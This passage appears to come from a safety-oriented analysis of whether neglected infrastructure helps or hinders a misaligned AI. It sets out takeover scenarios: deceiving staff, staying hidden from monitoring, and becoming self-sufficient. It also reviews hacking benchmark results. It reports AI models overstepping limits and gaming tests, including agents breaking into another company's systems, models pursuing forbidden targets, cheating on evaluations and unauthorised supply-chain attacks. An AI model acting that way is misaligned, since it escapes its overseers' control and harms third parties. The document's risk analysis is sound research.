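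He reasons that enough expert labour can already overcome most friction. A company that struggles to fit AI into its work could hire excellent consultants to study and reorganise the business, but there are too few of them. Real AI would supply as many as anyone wanted. It would also need fewer trials to learn, because it would think harder about which ones to run, and each copy could share what it learned with the rest.

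Krueger says he isn't describing a rogue AI that escapes from a laboratory, though he does not rule one out. Most of his post is about what slows the adoption of AI, and how AI companies use their products to win over customers and regulators. An AI that breaks into systems doesn't face those obstacles, but it also lacks some of the help that Krueger's AI would get. He expects real AI to learn a job as a new employee does, by shadowing staff and talking to them about their work. An AI in hiding could do this only by deceiving them.

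His point about sharing knowledge does apply here. Copies of an AI inside a plant's network could watch different parts of it and pool what they learned. They would learn faster that way, but they would still have to wait for events that happen once a year.

### Whether a flaw leads anywhere

The PHP episode is also a good test of how far "vulnerable" means "exploitable". There were 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations, and attackers had started trying before the fix, so many people expected a disaster. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, had expected a wave of mass break-ins but reported nine days after the announcement that it had not come. One start-up owner blamed the flaws for the theft of source code on the first day. But according to Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*,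 the first confirmed success appears to have come only after more than a week of attempts, and researchers caught it on decoy machines set up to attract attackers.

Whittaker's two main reasons are that the flaws were hard to exploit and that the researchers who found them kept the details quiet while the largest web hosts prepared repairs. He warns that many servers remain unrepaired and that the next such flaw may be easier to exploit.

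A count of vulnerable machines overstates what an attacker can immediately use, but those who think weak systems favour the AI can fairly reply that by how much depends on the attacker's skill. In 2024 the PHP maintainers saw no practical way to use these flaws. Two years later researchers found one, in code that had hardly changed, because they had better tools. Every old flaw dismissed as harmless may be worth re-examining for the same reason.

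The reply deals with whether an attacker can get in, not whether the access is useful. A bakery's website on a rented server may lead to nothing of value. In Forlini's article, the computer scientist David Nicol describes a hacked PHP server as an "entry point" to the network that hosts it, from which an attacker might go on to do significant damage. How often that network contains something an AI would want is unknown, and the 22.6 million figure doesn't measure it.

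### Whether entry leads to lasting control

An attacker needs only one opening to get in, but once it is inside, the advantage can shift to the defender, who needs to notice only one of its mistakes. Suppose an AI must take 20 steps to reach its goal, each with a 90% chance of going unnoticed. If the chances are independent, it completes all 20 unnoticed about 12% of the time.

The NCSC relies on a similar argument when it predicts, in the same report that warns of more attacks, that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own or run the environment, so they can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as acceptable behaviour. The agency adds that this advantage "is not a given" and takes investment, which a neglected organisation has usually not made. If nobody watches the logs and each step has a 99.5% chance of passing unnoticed, the same AI goes undetected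 about 90% of the time.

Weak systems would therefore help an AI stay in a network as well as enter it. Adkins and colleagues report that attackers are automating this work, including how they keep access and avoid detection. But staying on a waterworks' network is very different from running the waterworks, and they don't show that an AI skilled at the first would be skilled at the second.

Karnofsky answers, in effect, that the AI needs to control each system it breaks into only until it has copied itself, taken some money or found somewhere better to go. If thousands of organisations share a flaw, losing access to one sets it back little.

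This works best while nobody has connected the break-ins. Each one that defenders discover gives them evidence, and a fix for the shared flaw could close thousands of footholds at once. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people could act on them in time, because civil wars and revolutions often break out quickly. The AIs in his scenario would mostly behave well until they had a real chance of winning. Breaking into servers before then is hard to reconcile with behaving well, so an AI that followed this plan would do better to break into as few as possible.

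## The case that it depends on the stage and the aim

Both arguments could be right about different stages of the same intrusion. A neglected network has more openings and fewer people watching them, but missing records will hinder an intruder who wants something precise from it. If so, whether poor infrastructure slows or speeds a misaligned AI depends on what the AI is trying to do.

Scholars of cyber conflict drew a similar distinction before AI agents existed. Slayton also found, in the 2017 article, that attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks. According to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center based on that article, most of the apparent advantage comes from attackers' relatively simple goals and defenders' poor management. An AI would benefit from the same two factors if its goal were simple and its target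 badly managed.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) applies the idea to AI by looking for bottlenecks, the stages of an attack that are hardest for the attacker and so give defenders their best chance to disrupt it. If an AI wants to copy a council's payroll files, the bottleneck may be getting into the system, and poor upkeep removes it. An AI that wants to alter selected salaries for a year without anyone noticing meets its bottleneck later, and poor upkeep may make that stage harder for the AI.

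### Four aims compared

| Aim | Local knowledge it takes | How long the AI needs access | Likely effect of poor upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing data or computing power | Little | Briefly for data, continuously for computing power | Mostly helps the AI |
| Causing disruption | Little, unless only a chosen service must fail | Until the disruption starts | Helps the AI |
| Causing lasting physical damage | A lot about one site | Often months | Helps entry, hinders the rest |
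| Holding power for years | A lot about many sites | Years | Helps entry, hinders most of the rest |

An intruder who steals data can copy everything within reach and sort it later on other computers, where a wrong guess about which database is live does no harm. Stolen computing power is harder to keep, because the AI has to go on using a machine whose owner pays for the electricity and may notice that it has slowed down, though poor monitoring would help the AI keep its access.

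Disruption can be almost as easy. In *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Cary and Cebul (2020) note that ransomware and data-wiping programs may need only network access.

The economics writer Noah Smith describes a much larger disruption in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of it before long. If an AI then disabled that software, people could be starving within weeks, and there might be too few human programmers left to repair it. Smith doesn't rank this among the most likely disasters, because several companies make AI and people could probably ask a rival system for help. The attacking AI wouldn't need to know anything about particular farms. Old equipment would offer some protection,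 since a tractor without software would keep working.

In *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*, Smythe accuses American military leaders of confusing espionage and disruption with degradation, which means making an information system work less well. Smythe argues that the skill and expertise needed for degradation favour the defender. The British Library does not fit this claim well, because it was still rebuilding its systems a year after a criminal gang attacked it.

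Missing records matter most when the aim is lasting physical damage. Cary and Cebul explain that an intruder must break into the office network and then attack the machinery, which takes an engineer's knowledge as well as a hacker's. Some attackers have spent up to seven months on a network before acting. Even two factories that make the same product for the same company can have very different control systems. Hackers cannot reach some safety devices at all, such as a mechanical pressure valve with no network connection. But that protection is lost if the valve has rusted shut from neglect.

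But an intruder may sometimes be able to rehearse an attack. Cary and Cebul describe researchers who simulated a small water-treatment test plant using only its stored operating data. They found 27 attacks that made a simulated tank overflow, and further tests showed that such attacks could work on the physical test plant. The experiment left out the mechanical protection a real plant might have. Good records would therefore help an intruder, who would find it harder to simulate a plant that had never kept any.

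In 2020, Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to help only attackers who were already skilled, because someone still had to write the code and understand the machinery. AI agents can now write much of the code, so their forecast looks less reliable.

An AI that wants to hold power for years has to keep systems working as well as get into them. It would probably also have to control large, well-funded organisations. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI helps attackers least against such organisations, because larger networks produce more data and defensive AI tends to improve with more data. Its author calls the difference between attack and defence an "Automation Gap" and expects it to widen as the stakes rise. The essay's evidence runs only to early 2025. Its argument also assumes that large organisations collect usable data about their networks, but those with decades of undocumented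 systems may not.

### Dependence on power stations and people

An AI runs on chips in a data centre, which needs electricity, network connections and people to repair it. If the AI disrupts any of these, it may harm itself.

The research group AI Impacts makes this argument in a post replying to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined an AI killing everyone on Earth in the same second. The group argues that such an AI would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants and make the spare parts. Its specialised chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes a global supply chain in which much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads.

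Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which tests AI agents, made the condition more precise in January 2026. Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would destroy themselves too. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research institute RAND also lists the ability to carry on without human support as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. Vermeer argues that the AI would need this ability because it would still have work to do after society began to collapse.

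An attack can do serious harm while falling far short of extinction, and the argument is weaker for these smaller attacks. A blackout in one city need not affect a data centre on another continent. But the AI would have to predict where the damage would spread, which is hard when nobody has fully mapped the infrastructure. NotPetya's makers failed to predict how their program would spread, and it reached Russia's own state oil company.

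A stockpile is one possible answer to the dependence argument. Spare chips and solar panels could keep some copies running without a public grid, and a model that needed only a few chips could run longer on the same supply. But chips wear out and panels break, so a stockpile mostly gives the AI time to build something more permanent. Large-scale hoarding might also attract attention.

Robots could take over the repairs. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* suggests that robots building more robots might create the industry this requires in about a year, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. That industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which would be hard to hide.

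In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy Lee disagree by decades about when AI could do without people. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. He doubts that robots will soon be cheap and durable enough, since a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is not much use. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

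A post by AI Impacts argues that an AI that had never practised making chips or maintaining a grid would be risking its future on untested skills, but that people would notice practice by trial and error much more easily than hidden intentions. A reader objected that the post overstates such problems because it overlooks partial solutions that an AI trying to survive would look for.

Human helpers would be a partial solution. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory direct people who wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people because the work is so scattered. A mine in Chile, for example, needs workers on site. Cotra guesses that today's AIs also depend on tens of millions of people, but points out that if the number fell to thousands, a few defectors or coerced workers could matter a great deal. Old infrastructure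 probably raises the number, since running a power station with poor records takes more people who remember how it works.

An AI might also not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power. That is a reasonable argument about takeovers, but a short-sighted AI could still cause a blackout while pursuing an immediate goal. An AI's dependence on infrastructure also wouldn't protect people if the AI expected its developers to delete it next week, because it would have little to lose.

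Dependence on people does not rule out a takeover either. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly gain firm control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work. Such an AI would have good reason to keep the power stations running and retain the engineers who understand them.

### Retries and detection

The calculation below combines the effects of friction and poor monitoring, using numbers invented for illustration.

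Suppose an AI must complete 32 steps in a row, succeeds at each one 90% of the time, and gets no second tries. Its chance of completing all 32 is 0.9 to the 32nd power, or about 3%. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents behave roughly like this on a set of mostly software tasks. In Ord's model, a task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success.

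Intruders can often try again, though. Let each attempt succeed with probability *s*, and let defenders catch the AI and end the operation with probability *c*. Otherwise nothing changes and the AI makes another attempt. If *p* is its chance of eventually passing the step, then

*p* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *c*)*p*

because an attempt that changes nothing leaves the AI where it started. Solving this gives *p* = *s*/(*s* + *c*). Raising *p* to the 32nd power gives the chance of completing the whole operation.

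| Success per attempt (*s*) | Detection per attempt (*c*) | Chance of completing 32 steps | Average attempts in a completed operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 21% | 152 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 5% | 291 |
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 85% | 159 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 73% | 317 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100% | 160 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% | 320 |

Only the ratio of *c* to *s* affects the AI's chance of success, so friction that halves *s* hurts the AI as much as vigilance that doubles *c*. A neglected network probably lowers both. If missing documentation halves *s* from 0.2 to 0.1, and missing monitoring cuts *c* from 0.01 to 0.001, the AI's chance rises from 21% to 73%. Neglect helps the AI whenever it cuts *c* by a larger factor than *s*, and if *c* is zero, friction only delays the AI.

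The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that *s* and *c* stay constant. Independence is doubtful. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of METR's data in which repeated runs of the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. An AI that fails a step once may therefore be unable to do it at all. If each step has a 5% chance of being impossible for the AI, its chance of completing all 32 is at most 19%, even if nobody is watching. Its chance could be higher if there were a way through the network that avoided the impossible steps.

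The evidence on whether agents fail at a constant rate during a task is mixed. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis after an analysis by Gus Hamilton suggested that agents become less likely to fail as they progress. Zhao shows that the data cannot establish this. Easier kinds of task supply most of the successes on long tasks, so the average failure rate can appear to fall with length even if it is constant within every task.

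Zhao also ran four experiments testing two AI models on an artificial task. When asked for twice as many steps, the models were less accurate on average on the opening steps, which were the same in the short and long versions. Much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read. If real intrusions work similarly, short tests would overestimate *s* for a long operation.

The chance of detection is unlikely to stay constant either. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, points out that discovery becomes more likely as an intrusion spreads to more systems. Suppose *s* is 0.2 throughout, while *c* is 0.001 for the first 16 steps and 0.01 for the rest. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then 42%, compared with 85% if *c* stayed at 0.001. Delay could also make the AI more likely to be caught, since a slower attempt would face more checks if defenders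 ran one every night.

When an attempt fails, the AI might learn from it, which would raise *s*, or it might break something and alert the staff. According to Cary and Cebul, defenders reportedly discovered one spying program in 2014 because it had accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant.

The calculation covers a single network, whereas an AI could attack many. If it had a 5% chance of success at each of 100 networks, and the outcomes were independent, it would have more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Attacking many networks suits theft, because almost any victim with money or suitable chips will do, but it is little use to an AI that needs to control one particular power station. The outcomes would not be independent if the first victim to catch the AI warned the others.

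### The cruxes

The disagreement depends partly on how realistic the tests are. People who emphasise friction should expect AI models to do much worse on live networks than on simulated ones. If the same model did about as well on both, that would be strong evidence against their view, at least as it applies to getting in and spreading.

Detection matters because a small change in *c* can outweigh a large change in *s*. The useful figure is how often defenders stop an automated intruder before it achieves its aim. An average across all organisations could be misleading, since an AI that can choose its targets would look for those where nobody reads the logs.

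An AI's skill at breaking into plants doesn't settle whether it could control the machinery inside. The argument that friction slows an AI down would be much weaker if an AI produced a lasting effect of its choice at an unfamiliar plant without months of preparation. It would support the argument if attackers repeatedly got into plants and managed only to stop the machinery when they had been trying to do more.

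The main remaining question is whether the AI or the infrastructure's owner is delayed longer. If missing records delay the AI by a month but delay the owner's installation of a fix by two months, the AI gains a month.

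## What simulated networks and hacking benchmarks show

If operational friction protects real networks, AI models should do well on simplified hacking tests and worse as the tests become more realistic. Researchers have built tests ranging from single puzzles to whole company networks, some with another AI defending them. The results give a rough idea of how much each added difficulty hinders an attacker.

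### Puzzles and the trend in task length

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a set of 96 self-contained tasks that each test a particular skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts them into four levels, from tasks suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to tasks suited to a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Before April 2025 no model could complete a task at the hardest level. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed tasks at that level 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

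AISI also uses these tasks to measure the length of task that models can complete. It estimates how long an expert would need for each one, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. At that rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

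Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's figures for software tasks in general imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

The exact rate is much less certain than the direction. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the set can no longer measure the full ability of the best models.

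The trend also measures little of the friction in real networks. An expert working on a self-contained puzzle spends the time solving it, but in an old hospital network might spend many hours finding out what the machines are for. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists the puzzles' lack of realism, limited complexity and poor representation of defensive monitoring among AISI's reasons for moving to cyber ranges.

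### What a bigger budget buys

Test results depend heavily on how much computing the testers allow, which they usually limit in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates the trend, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a length for them. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI has since found that raising the limits also changes how fast the best models appear to be improving.

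Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. The consulting firm Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). A model's failure in one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that it could never succeed.

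A misaligned AI might have a smaller budget than the testers allow, because it would have to pay for its computing or steal it. But AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a single stolen company card could pay for dozens of runs.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours.

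In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 runs, while GPT-5.5 finished 3.

Ten runs are too few to show how much the later version improved. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that wide would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The improvement is probably real, because the later version also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete.

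If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing 3 runs in 10 would require passing each step about 96% of the time, and finishing 6 in 10 would require about 98%. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore double the number of successful long attacks. Likewise, an awkward network that makes each step slightly less reliable can halve that number.

Some steps are harder than others. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from such results whether a model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. Friction would make the second problem worse, since a cluttered network gives the model more to keep track of.

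AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. No one was defending The Last Ones, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

Models that anyone can download trail the leading models by months. One of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well on the self-contained tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, the gap was closer to seven months. People can often remove the safeguards from downloadable models, and no developer can withdraw them. The abilities that AISI measured in the leading models may therefore be available within a year on computers that no developer monitors, though AISI warns that downloadable models may not match the leading models' most recent jumps in ability.

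### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much better maintained network that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI wanted to learn whether a model could find its own way through a network whose security design had been reviewed by experts. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route planted by its builders. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

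The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, and the model had to gain administrative control of the research section. AISI told it only the objective. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median times and costs.

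| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

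GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model with an 80% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. Even an 80% rate would be remarkable on a network that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected "to hold for a lot longer".

The models formed hypotheses about the defences, ran experiments to test them, carried what they learned from one system to another, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It matters for the argument about friction because a model that can learn how an unfamiliar network behaves by experimenting on it depends less on written records. However, an intruder on a live network would have to worry about the consequences of its experiments, which these models did not.

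Zero Energy was also orderly, because specialists had set it up according to good practice. The models had no map of it, but a model that knew good practice could make sensible guesses about what it would find. The same kind of guess may well be wrong on the council's payroll server.

### How far the Zero Energy result goes

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and says the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use. This matters a great deal for judging what a criminal could do with an ordinary subscription, but less for judging a misaligned AI, because safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests do little to restrain one pursuing its own aims. A developer's monitoring could still stop such a model while it ran on the developer's computers.

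Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was monitoring it and responding to the attack. The test therefore gives no evidence about whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or do real damage on a live network.

A configuration error also started the models closer to their target than AISI had intended. They could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no credentials. AISI says they effectively started from a position of assumed compromise, as though someone had already gained a foothold. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about spreading through a network than about getting into one. The next version of the range will test the two separately.

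The head start alone doesn't explain the success, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range. Specialists had spent five months securing the small network, and a national agency had reviewed the design, but the error still left an unintended opening. Organisations with thousands of machines and less expert help will presumably leave more openings.

Some other features made the attack easier. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation. The systems also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, though AISI ran the GPT-6.2 Astra test in November. Many real organisations are at least that far behind with their updates. Finally, the model only had to obtain one particular secret and did not have to use it.

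Other features probably made the task harder. The network had no staff for the models to deceive. The models also had no internet access, and the network had no cloud services or forgotten old machines, any of which might have offered another way in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a better harness, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved them.

The Zero Energy result weakens the case that poor maintenance speeds up an AI, at least for the strongest models. If a model can take over a well-maintained but unmonitored network in 15 hours for $168, poor maintenance can save it at most 15 hours and $168 at that stage. Neglect would then help the AI mainly because nobody is monitoring the network. For weaker models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the attack succeeds may still depend on maintenance.

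### Old flaws and new ones

An AI's success on a real network also depends on whether it can exploit flaws in real products. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested this in September 2026. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

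| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be hard than on those it had rated medium. Specialists seem not to be very good at predicting what an AI will find difficult, so anyone who relies on a system being difficult for people as a defence may be less protected than they expect.

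GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during these tests. One affected several versions of a widely used database program, including the latest. However, Irregular reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. For example, the model broke into part of a common web browser, but the testers had switched off a protective layer that a real attacker would also have to defeat.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) is less reassuring. It reports that in the company's own expert-led assessments, the model could break out of a hardened browser and take control of the computer running it. The two companies may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have been better at eliciting the model's abilities. Either way, the failures in Irregular's tests are weak evidence of a lasting limit.

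Irregular's result is compatible with Zero Energy. A leading browser is a single product whose makers have spent years fixing its flaws. A company network joins many products, and an intruder can exploit how somebody configured them, which is where much of an old network's weakness lies.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. OpenAI says Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives Astra's score on that test as 39.0%.

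The fall from 100% to 39% suggests that much of the perfect score came from familiarity with the flaws, although the newer flaws may also have been harder, and the sample of 20 is small. The lower figure is the better guide to ability for most questions about AI, but old infrastructure may be an exception. People have written at length about the kind of flaws found in a server that nobody has updated for eight years, and a model can still use a solution it has memorized. Memorization would help less with an obscure program that only a few councils bought, because the training data would contain little about it.

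### Avoiding notice

Progress has been uneven across Irregular's smaller, more specific challenges. Average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 94% to 100% at attacking simulated networks, but only from 51% to 52% at evasion, which means avoiding detection and defences.

Better exploitation can still make up for some of this. In the calculation with *s* and *c*, doubling the success rate helped the AI as much as halving the detection rate, so its chance of finishing unnoticed could rise even if it got no better at evading detection.

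*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested models on several networks resembling company networks and found weaknesses consistent with Irregular's result. The models could exploit real flaws and get past some defences on individual machines. But they missed less visible ways in, varied a lot from run to run, struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in, and left warning signs when they faced defences. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, whose results on Zero Energy suggest that models now have less difficulty with long sequences, but no comparable result suggests that they have stopped leaving warning signs.

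In simulations, AI attackers succeed much less often against an active defender. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), they succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time on undefended networks, and between 0% and 55% once the researchers added AI defenders. In one scenario, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In another, modelled on a company, it cut the number of machines lost by 45% and made the attacker take three times as long.

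These defenders had an easier job than defenders in a real hospital would. The largest of these simulations had about 30 machines, and disconnecting a suspicious one did no harm. In a hospital with poor records, nobody may know whether that machine also sends test results to the wards, so a defender might hesitate or wait for permission, which could slow the response considerably.

### Size and missing information

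Most tests change many conditions at once, which makes it hard to tell how much any one of them matters. *RangeFactory* (2026) separates some of them. It placed each of 287 different sequences of attack steps in four versions of a network that differed in size, making 1,148 tests, and ran four models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, once on each test under each condition.

The models' success rates were about ten percentage points lower on the largest networks than on the smallest. The models also took 51–74% more actions and needed 71–84% more time. So clutter, at least in the form of extra machines, slows an AI and causes failures. But each run was limited to one hour, so some of the extra failures may have been attacks that ran out of time.

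If clutter mostly adds work, an AI can do that work by spending more money. If GPT-6.2 Astra's costs on Zero Energy rose by 74%, its median run would cost about $290 instead of $168. The extra time would matter more on a network with an active defender, who would have longer to notice the AI.

In the same experiment, all four models did substantially better when the researchers told them which programs to attack and which known flaws those programs had. Less detailed hints made only a modest difference. A real intruder could get these details by finding the victim's own list of machines and unfixed flaws. An organisation that has never made such a list cannot leak it, so missing records would give it a little protection, but it also cannot fix flaws it doesn't know about.

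Neither condition quite reproduces an old network. Extra machines that all follow the same pattern are easier to understand than a smaller number that different people set up over 20 years. The researchers withheld information about how to break in, whereas the knowledge missing from a council's payroll system is mostly about what the system does.

### Cheating

AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In a hacking test, a model cheats when it reaches the goal in a way the designers did not intend, for example by finding the answer in the software that runs the test. Cheating can inflate scores.

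A shortcut distorts a benchmark's results more when real networks have no equivalent. A model that finds an answer left in the test software, for example, has shown little about whether it could break into a hospital network. Exploiting a configuration mistake that the designers overlooked is more informative, because real networks are full of such mistakes and a real intruder may use any route that works.

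OpenAI built a test for cheating after agents working on a hacking benchmark broke into another company's systems. It gave models the hardest tasks from that benchmark and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately, which makes its other scores somewhat easier to trust.

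Later in September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did break the rules in a different set of simulations, where it carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

### The friction that the tests leave out

| Difficulty for an intruder | Do the tests include it? |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar network, no map supplied | Yes |
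| Steps that fail and tools that break | Yes |
| Large numbers of machines | Only up to a few dozen in the ranges with published sizes |
| A defender who responds | In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, but not in AISI's ranges |
| Decades of inconsistent old software | No |
| Knowledge that only the staff have | No |
| Lasting consequences for a mistake | No |
| An aim whose success is hard to check | No |

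The tests include most of what an intruder encounters while spreading through a network, and the best models can now handle it. This counts against any version of the friction argument in which an AI gets lost or gives up as soon as it enters an unfamiliar network.

The absence of old software could bias the results in either direction. An abandoned server might have given the models a quicker route through Zero Energy, or it might have crashed when they interacted with it and cut them off from the machines behind it. A useful experiment would run the same model on two versions of one network, one orderly and the other with 20 years of undocumented changes. *RangeFactory* makes a similar comparison by varying network size, but it does not vary disorder.

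A model that ruins a simulated network loses only that run, because the next run starts from a fresh copy. An intruder on a live network can't start over, and the staff might change their passwords after the first attempt.

The remaining omissions concern the last stage of an intrusion. In Zero Energy, the model got a clear signal of success when it obtained the secret. An AI trying to alter selected salaries for a year without anyone noticing would get no such signal. It might learn of a mistake only when an employee complained or auditors arrived, and no run in these tests lasted long enough to include an audit.

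## What tests on live networks show

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) describes the fullest public test of AI agents on a live network. The test took place in 2025 on a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan compared ten professional penetration testers with six existing AI agents and with ARTEMIS, an agent the researchers had built.

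The university's network consisted mostly of Unix machines, with some Windows computers, embedded systems and internet-connected devices. The university scanned it for known flaws every month and set deadlines for fixing them. All ten professionals still found at least one critical flaw, one that gave them control of a system. Together they found 49 distinct flaws, most of which were each found by only one or two people, so the network evidently had more flaws than any one tester could find in the time.

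### Rules and scoring

The university's policy on reporting flaws gave the testers legal protection and banned destructive actions. Each professional was paid $2,000 and had an account with a student's permissions and about ten hours to work, spread over four days. The agents used the same kind of computer as the professionals. A researcher watched every agent throughout and could shut it down, while a university IT employee watched the network's logs. Nobody had to intervene, because no agent left the permitted part of the network or did anything unsafe.

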